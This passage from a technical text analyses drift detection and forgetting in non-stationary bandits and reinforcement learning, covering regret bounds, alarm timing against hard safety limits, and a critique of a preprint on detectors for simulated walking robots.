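No agent can improve on this order. In the worst case that Besbes and colleagues construct, one randomly chosen arm in each block is better than the others by about √(K/Δ). This gap is too small to detect before the block ends, so the agent loses about that much in every round. The arithmetic behind their printed constant of 1/8 doesn't quite work, because it subtracts 0.536 from 0.5, which is negative. Choosing a smaller gap fixes this.

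If the means drift steadily by r per round, then V = rT and the regret per round is of order

$$(Kr)^{1/3}.$$

This goes to zero as the drift slows. With two arms, and ignoring constants, it is about 0.06 for a drift of 0.0001 per round and 0.013 for a drift of 0.000001.

Besbes and colleagues tested their predicted growth rate for regret on two arms whose means follow opposite sine waves. With the variation budget V fixed at 3 and runs of 3,000 to 40,000 rounds, regret grew as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. When V grew as the square root of T, the exponent was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83. In that case, V is 300 at 10,000 rounds, so the algorithm restarts about every 12 rounds, which is too often to learn much.

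Rexp3 restarts without an alarm, but a rough calculation suggests that an agent that restarts only on alarms can also achieve the best possible exponent of r in its per-round loss. Against a fixed baseline, the mean has moved by $(6h\sigma^2r)^{1/3}$ when the alarm comes, so until then the agent loses at most about that much per round on the arm it is playing. If alarms come n rounds apart, relearning adds a loss of about √(K/n) per round. Since n grows as $r^{-2/3}$, this loss also shrinks as the cube root of r.

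The calculation assumes the detector gets data from every arm in every round. If the agent spends a share α of its rounds on forced exploration, a neglected arm supplies data in only α/K of all rounds, and it can improve by about $(6h\sigma^2rK/\alpha)^{1/3}$ before the alarm. The forced pulls lose up to α per round. The two losses balance when α is of order $(Kr)^{1/4}$. With two arms and a drift of 0.000001, this gives a loss of about 0.04 per round instead of 0.013. The loss still vanishes as the drift slows, but less quickly.

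### DAL under drift

DAL, which restarts a stationary learner when a detector raises an alarm, has no regret theorem for drift, but Gerogiannis and colleagues tested it under drift in simulations of linear, generalized linear and self-concordant bandits. In a linear bandit, the mean reward is a weighted sum. In their generalized linear bandit, it is an S-shaped function of that sum. Their self-concordant bandit uses the same function, but its rewards are 0 or 1.

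In each round, the weights took a random step of length at most δ. The competitor, WeightUCB, gives older observations less weight, and it received the true amount of variation in each run. DAL received no such information. The results are averages over 30 runs for each value of δ:

- In linear bandits, DAL had lower regret up to about δ = 0.1, and WeightUCB had lower regret beyond that.
- In self-concordant bandits, WeightUCB's regret was 3.4 times DAL's at the smallest δ, and it overtook DAL beyond about δ = 1.
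- In generalized linear bandits, WeightUCB's regret was 7.3 times DAL's at the smallest δ and still 3–4% higher at δ = 1, the largest value tested.

DAL lost where drift was fast. The random steps carry the weights across the radius of their allowed range in about 140 rounds at δ = 0.1 in the linear bandit, and in about 11 at δ = 1 in the self-concordant bandit. A detector then has little time to gather evidence before the environment changes again. The large gaps at the smallest δ are probably weak evidence about detection, since an agent that almost never needs to restart is just its base learner. They suggest that constant forgetting, or WeightUCB's cautious settings, hurt performance a lot when there is little to forget.

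The argument against alarms concerns drift that keeps going one way, whereas a random walk keeps changing direction. Gerogiannis and colleagues' other drift benchmarks are closer to one-way drift. In their linear version, the weights move in a straight line between two points over 50,000 rounds, and no action's mean can change by more than 0.00004 per round. If the agent plays an action in every round and has a good baseline for it, the action's mean will have moved by less than 0.04 when the evidence reaches DAL's threshold. If it plays the action in a tenth of the rounds, the figure is about 0.08. Gerogiannis and colleagues report that DAL performed well on these benchmarks, as one would expect when drift can do so little harm before an alarm.

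### A limit that the system must never cross

Average reward can absorb a brief large loss, but some systems have a limit that they must not cross even once. Suppose that harm occurs as soon as a mean has moved by M from its baseline. At a drift of r per step, this happens after M/r steps. The alarm comes, on average, when the mean has moved by $(6h\sigma^2r)^{1/3}$, so it precedes the breach only if

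$$r < \frac{M^3}{6h\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose a breach occurs once the mean has moved by M = 0.5σ, and the alarm threshold is h = 9.2. The alarm then comes before the breach only if the drift is slower than about 0.0023σ per step. At 0.001σ per step, the alarm comes when the mean has moved by 0.38σ, before the breach. At 0.01σ per step, the breach comes after 50 steps and the alarm after 82.

Here, too, the danger is fast drift, because slow drift gives the detector more time. A jump larger than the permitted movement M breaches the limit before any detector can respond. Halving M cuts the highest safe drift rate to one eighth, while averaging four independent sensors raises it only fourfold.

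These figures are averages, so they aren't enough for a limit that must never be crossed. At the fastest drift the formula allows, the alarm comes before the breach only about half the time. The evidence at the moment of the breach has a mean of M³/(6σ²r) and a variance of twice that. For a 99% chance of an alarm before the breach, the mean has to be about 26 instead of 9.2, so the drift must be slower than about 0.0008σ per step. If the system then needs 100 steps to respond, it must leave room for another 0.08σ of drift.

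Slow drift defeats the safeguard when the reference moves. In the earlier example with two windows of 100 observations, the mean crosses M = 0.5σ after 500 steps, probably without an alarm.

### Robots that fall before the alarm

In the March 2026 preprint *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong tested alarms on four simulated robots that had learned to walk or run. Each robot had a world model, a neural network that predicts its next sensor readings from its current readings and action. The alarms monitored the prediction error, the squared distance between the predicted and actual readings.

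Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the velocity readings that grew by ε per step, reaching 700ε by the end. The robot's body and the ground stayed the same. Hong tested three kinds of detector with 16 values of ε from 0.0001 to 0.5, running 80 episodes for each condition. One detector tracked a smoothed average of the prediction error, another tracked the variance of the prediction error, and the third compared individual prediction errors with the largest 5% or 1% of those seen before the drift.

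For every detector, the share of episodes with an alarm rose steeply from near 0% to near 100% as ε increased. The table shows the range of thresholds for the smoothed-average detector across its settings. The last column shows the sensor error that drift at that rate would reach after 700 steps.

| Robot | Prediction error without drift | Threshold for ε | Sensor error after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
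| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.2–2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.2–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |

A more accurate world model didn't lower the thresholds. Enlarging HalfCheetah's network cut its normal prediction error from 0.254 to 0.145, but the detection curves barely changed, because the detector measures errors relative to their usual spread. Hopper had the most accurate model and the highest threshold. Within each robot, a simple formula based on the detector's settings predicted the threshold well, but one formula for all four robots explained only 45% of the variation in thresholds.

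The experiment shows only that drift below the threshold went undetected for 700 steps, though Hong describes it as never detected. The detectors use a fixed reference from before the drift, and the sensor error keeps growing. If an alarm requires the error to reach a certain size, drift at half the threshold rate should trigger one in 1,400 steps. The threshold would then depend on the length of the episode as much as on the drift.

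Hopper, which has one leg, is the most worrying case. It fell in more than 99% of episodes at nearly all drift rates. When the sensor error grew by 0.05 per step (ε = 0.05), 500 times the slowest rate tested, Hopper fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector raised an alarm. Hong calls this "collapse before awareness" and estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifted data. This is the fast-drift failure that the formula for M predicts.

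But Hopper also fell in nearly all episodes at drift rates well below its detection threshold, which does support the argument against alarms. None of the three detectors adds up evidence over hundreds of steps, so they respond only once the sensor error is fairly large, however slowly it grows. If the robot can't tolerate an error that large, it falls without an alarm.

Hopper fell in about half the episodes even with almost no drift, so the drift explains at most the increase in falls from about 50% to over 99%. Because Hopper is so unstable without drift, a detector has little time in any case.

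Hong tried CUSUM, which adds up evidence over time, but it raised false alarms in over 95% of episodes without drift. Hong concludes that CUSUM is fundamentally unsuited to prediction errors because the errors are not stationary. As an earlier section showed, correlated data can also make false alarms far more common than planned, and a higher threshold can correct this. Hong doesn't report results for CUSUM with such a threshold, so the false alarms don't rule the method out.

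The preprint's boldest claim is that no detector can pick up periodic drift. Hong replaced the growing error with a sine wave, ε sin(2π × 0.01t), which completes a cycle every 100 steps. Detection rates were indistinguishable from zero for every robot and detector, even at ε = 0.5. Hong attributes this to positive and negative errors canceling over each cycle.

That explanation doesn't fit the measurement, because a squared distance counts errors of either sign as positive. The comparison is also uneven, because at the same ε the sine wave peaks at ε while the ramp reaches 700ε, and the ramp's average squared error is over 300,000 times larger. At ε = 0.01 in HalfCheetah, Hong measured prediction-error power at 201.6 times its normal level under the ramp and 0.8 times under the sine wave. A fair test would give both the same peak.

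The difference in size doesn't explain everything. A sine wave with ε = 0.5 reaches a larger sensor error than some of the ramps that detectors caught in HalfCheetah and Ant. The Walker2d result is even harder to explain, because its detectors raised alarms in 12–44% of episodes with almost no drift. They should have raised at least some under the sine wave, even if they couldn't detect it. Hong plans to release the code on publication, which may make it possible to find out what happened.

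### Methods that forget without an alarm

An agent can also allow for drift all the time, whether or not it detects any. Most such methods need advance knowledge of the drift:

| Method | What the designer must know about the drift |
|---|---|
| Sliding window or discounting | Total drift over the run |
| Scheduled restarts | Total drift over the run |
| Drift treated as model error | Total movement of the weights |
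| Widened confidence set | Total change in rewards and in transitions |
| Confidence set with a drift allowance | Largest drift per step |
| Fixed limit on actions | Nothing |

An agent with a sliding window uses only its latest W observations. Under steady drift at rate r, their average lags the current mean by about rW/2 and has noise σ/√W. Discounting multiplies each observation's weight by a factor γ at every step, which gives almost the same noise and lag as a window of 2/(1 − γ) observations. A factor of 0.999 corresponds to a window of 2,000. With either method, the best memory length grows as $(\sigma/r)^{2/3}$, so the designer must know r to choose it.

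An agent can learn the window length instead. *Bandit-over-bandit* methods divide the run into blocks, and a second bandit algorithm chooses a window length for each block based on the rewards that each length has earned so far. In the simulations in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018), where the algorithms weren't given the variation budget of $T^{1/3}$, this method had much lower regret than a sliding window alone.

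The second bandit adds regret of order $T^{3/4}$ in the usual analysis. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 for a million rounds and V = 1, compared with 10,000 for a method that knows V. The extra regret matters most when drift is slow, and it exceeds the loss from drift itself whenever V is below about $T^{1/4}$, or 32 in this example.

For two arms and a drift of 0.000001 per round, Rexp3's recommended interval between scheduled restarts is about 11,000 rounds. A wrong guess about the total drift, V, is tolerable, but overestimating it is safer than underestimating it. If the designer guesses eight times too much drift, the interval is a quarter of the recommended length, and Besbes and colleagues' regret bound rises by about 24%. If the designer guesses eight times too little, the bound roughly doubles.

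**Drift treated as model error.** In many linear bandit problems, the set of available actions changes every round, as when a website can show only certain ads to a given user. The best action can then change from round to round even if the weights stay fixed, so the usual comparison with one best action per block no longer works. Hu, Yao and colleagues proposed a way to handle this in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (July 2026).

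The method treats the weights as fixed at their values at the start of each block and counts any later drift as error in the linear model. If the weights move by at most P' during the block and no action vector is longer than L, the error in any mean reward is at most LP'. The agent runs several learners, each designed for a different amount of error, and a master algorithm learns which to rely on. A block of n rounds then has regret of order √n + nLP', and the agent doesn't need to know P'.

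Restarting at the right interval gives total regret of order $T^{2/3}P^{1/3}$, where P is the total movement of the weights. Earlier guarantees for changing action sets were of order $T^{3/4}P^{1/4}$. With a million rounds and P = 1, that is 10,000 instead of about 32,000, ignoring constants. Choosing the interval still requires knowing P. If it is unknown, Hu and colleagues suggest adding a bandit-over-bandit layer, which adds the usual extra regret. They proved their results but ran no experiments.

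**Widened confidence sets.** In an environment with states, forgetting old data isn't always enough. An earlier section described a room in which the agent tries each door only while it fails to lead out, and so concludes that leaving is nearly impossible. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a sliding window doesn't prevent this. Their example has two states. At any time, each state has an action that leads to the other in a single step, but which action does so changes. An unlucky agent moves between the states only twice in a window of W steps. With a window of 10,000, it would estimate from its data that the trip takes about 2,500 steps. Even under the most favorable model in its confidence set, the trip takes at least on the order of √(W/log W) steps.

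The algorithm widens the confidence set for every transition distribution by a constant η. The agent can plan well whenever the widened set contains the current world. When it doesn't, the transition probabilities must have moved by more than η within the window, and the variation budget limits how often that can happen. Widening reduces reward by about Dη per step, where D is the longest expected time the agent needs to travel between two states. The best η balances this loss against the loss from periods when the set misses the current world.

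With 10 states, 4 actions, a million steps and a budget of 1 each for rewards and transitions, their formulas give a window of about 16,000 steps and η of about 0.18. Widening makes no difference here. If the agent visits all state-action pairs equally often, it has about 400 samples of each, and the ordinary confidence radius is about 2.1. The largest possible distance is 2, so the set contains every model even without widening. The guarantee becomes useful only in much longer runs.

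A designer who doesn't know the budgets can still choose W and η, but the regret bound then grows in proportion to the total change instead of its fourth root. Cheung and colleagues also give a version in which a second bandit algorithm picks W and η for each block. This version's regret bound has the same order as when the budgets are known, $T^{3/4}$ times the fourth root of the total change.

### A confidence set that stops shrinking

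An agent that allows for drift can't become ever more certain. Suppose that a mean may drift by up to r = 0.0001σ per step and that the agent averages its latest n samples. Noise contributes about 3σ/√n to the half-width of its interval, and lag contributes up to rn/2:

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\sqrt n} + \frac{rn}{2}.$$

| Samples | Noise | Drift | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.300σ | 0.005σ | 0.305σ |
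| 970 | 0.096σ | 0.049σ | 0.145σ |
| 3,000 | 0.055σ | 0.150σ | 0.205σ |
| 10,000 | 0.030σ | 0.500σ | 0.530σ |

The interval is narrowest, about 0.145σ either side, near 970 samples. Beyond that, each older sample adds more uncertainty from drift than it removes from noise, and an interval from 10,000 samples is wider than one from 100. The agent should use its latest 970 samples, and its interval will never be narrower than it is at that point. In general, the best number of samples is $(3\sigma/r)^{2/3}$ and the smallest half-width is $1.5(9\sigma^2r)^{1/3}$, so drift eight times slower makes the interval half as wide.

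The agent can use this set to enforce a hard limit without an alarm. If harm occurs when the mean has moved by M = 0.5σ, the agent stops as soon as any value in the set reaches 0.5σ, which happens when its estimate reaches 0.355σ. If the set contains the true movement, that movement is then between 0.21σ and 0.5σ. The agent may stop earlier than necessary, but it doesn't have to establish that anything has changed. A 3σ interval misses the true value in about 0.3% of checks, so a system that checks constantly needs a wider one.

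A drift allowance works only if the half-width of the agent's set is smaller than M, which requires the drift rate r to be below about M³/(30σ²). The condition for an alarm has the same form because both methods must estimate a moving quantity from noisy data. When drift is faster than these conditions allow, the alarm comes after the breach, while an agent with a drift allowance never acts because its set always includes a harmful value.

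This protection depends on the assumed drift rate r. If the true drift is ten times faster, at 0.001σ per step, the average of 970 samples lags by 0.49σ, more than three times the interval's half-width of 0.145σ. If the designer assumes a rate ten times too high, the half-width rises to 0.31σ, which is still below M but leaves the agent less room to operate.

The drift rate matters less if the safeguard is a fixed limit. A cap on a drug dose or on the force a robot may apply needs no estimate of drift, because it holds however the world changes, but it also restricts the system when nothing has changed. An expiry date on a calibration is a compromise that needs a bound on the drift rate but no detector. With M = 0.5σ and a drift of at most 0.0001σ per step, a calibration stays safe for 5,000 steps, after which the system stops until someone has measured it against the original standard.

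A limit on a measured quantity is reliable only if the measurement is. In Hong's experiments, the sensors themselves drifted, so a rule that stopped the robot when its velocity readings passed a fixed value would have used the same corrupted readings. Such a rule needs a separate sensor, or regular checks of the existing one against something that doesn't drift.
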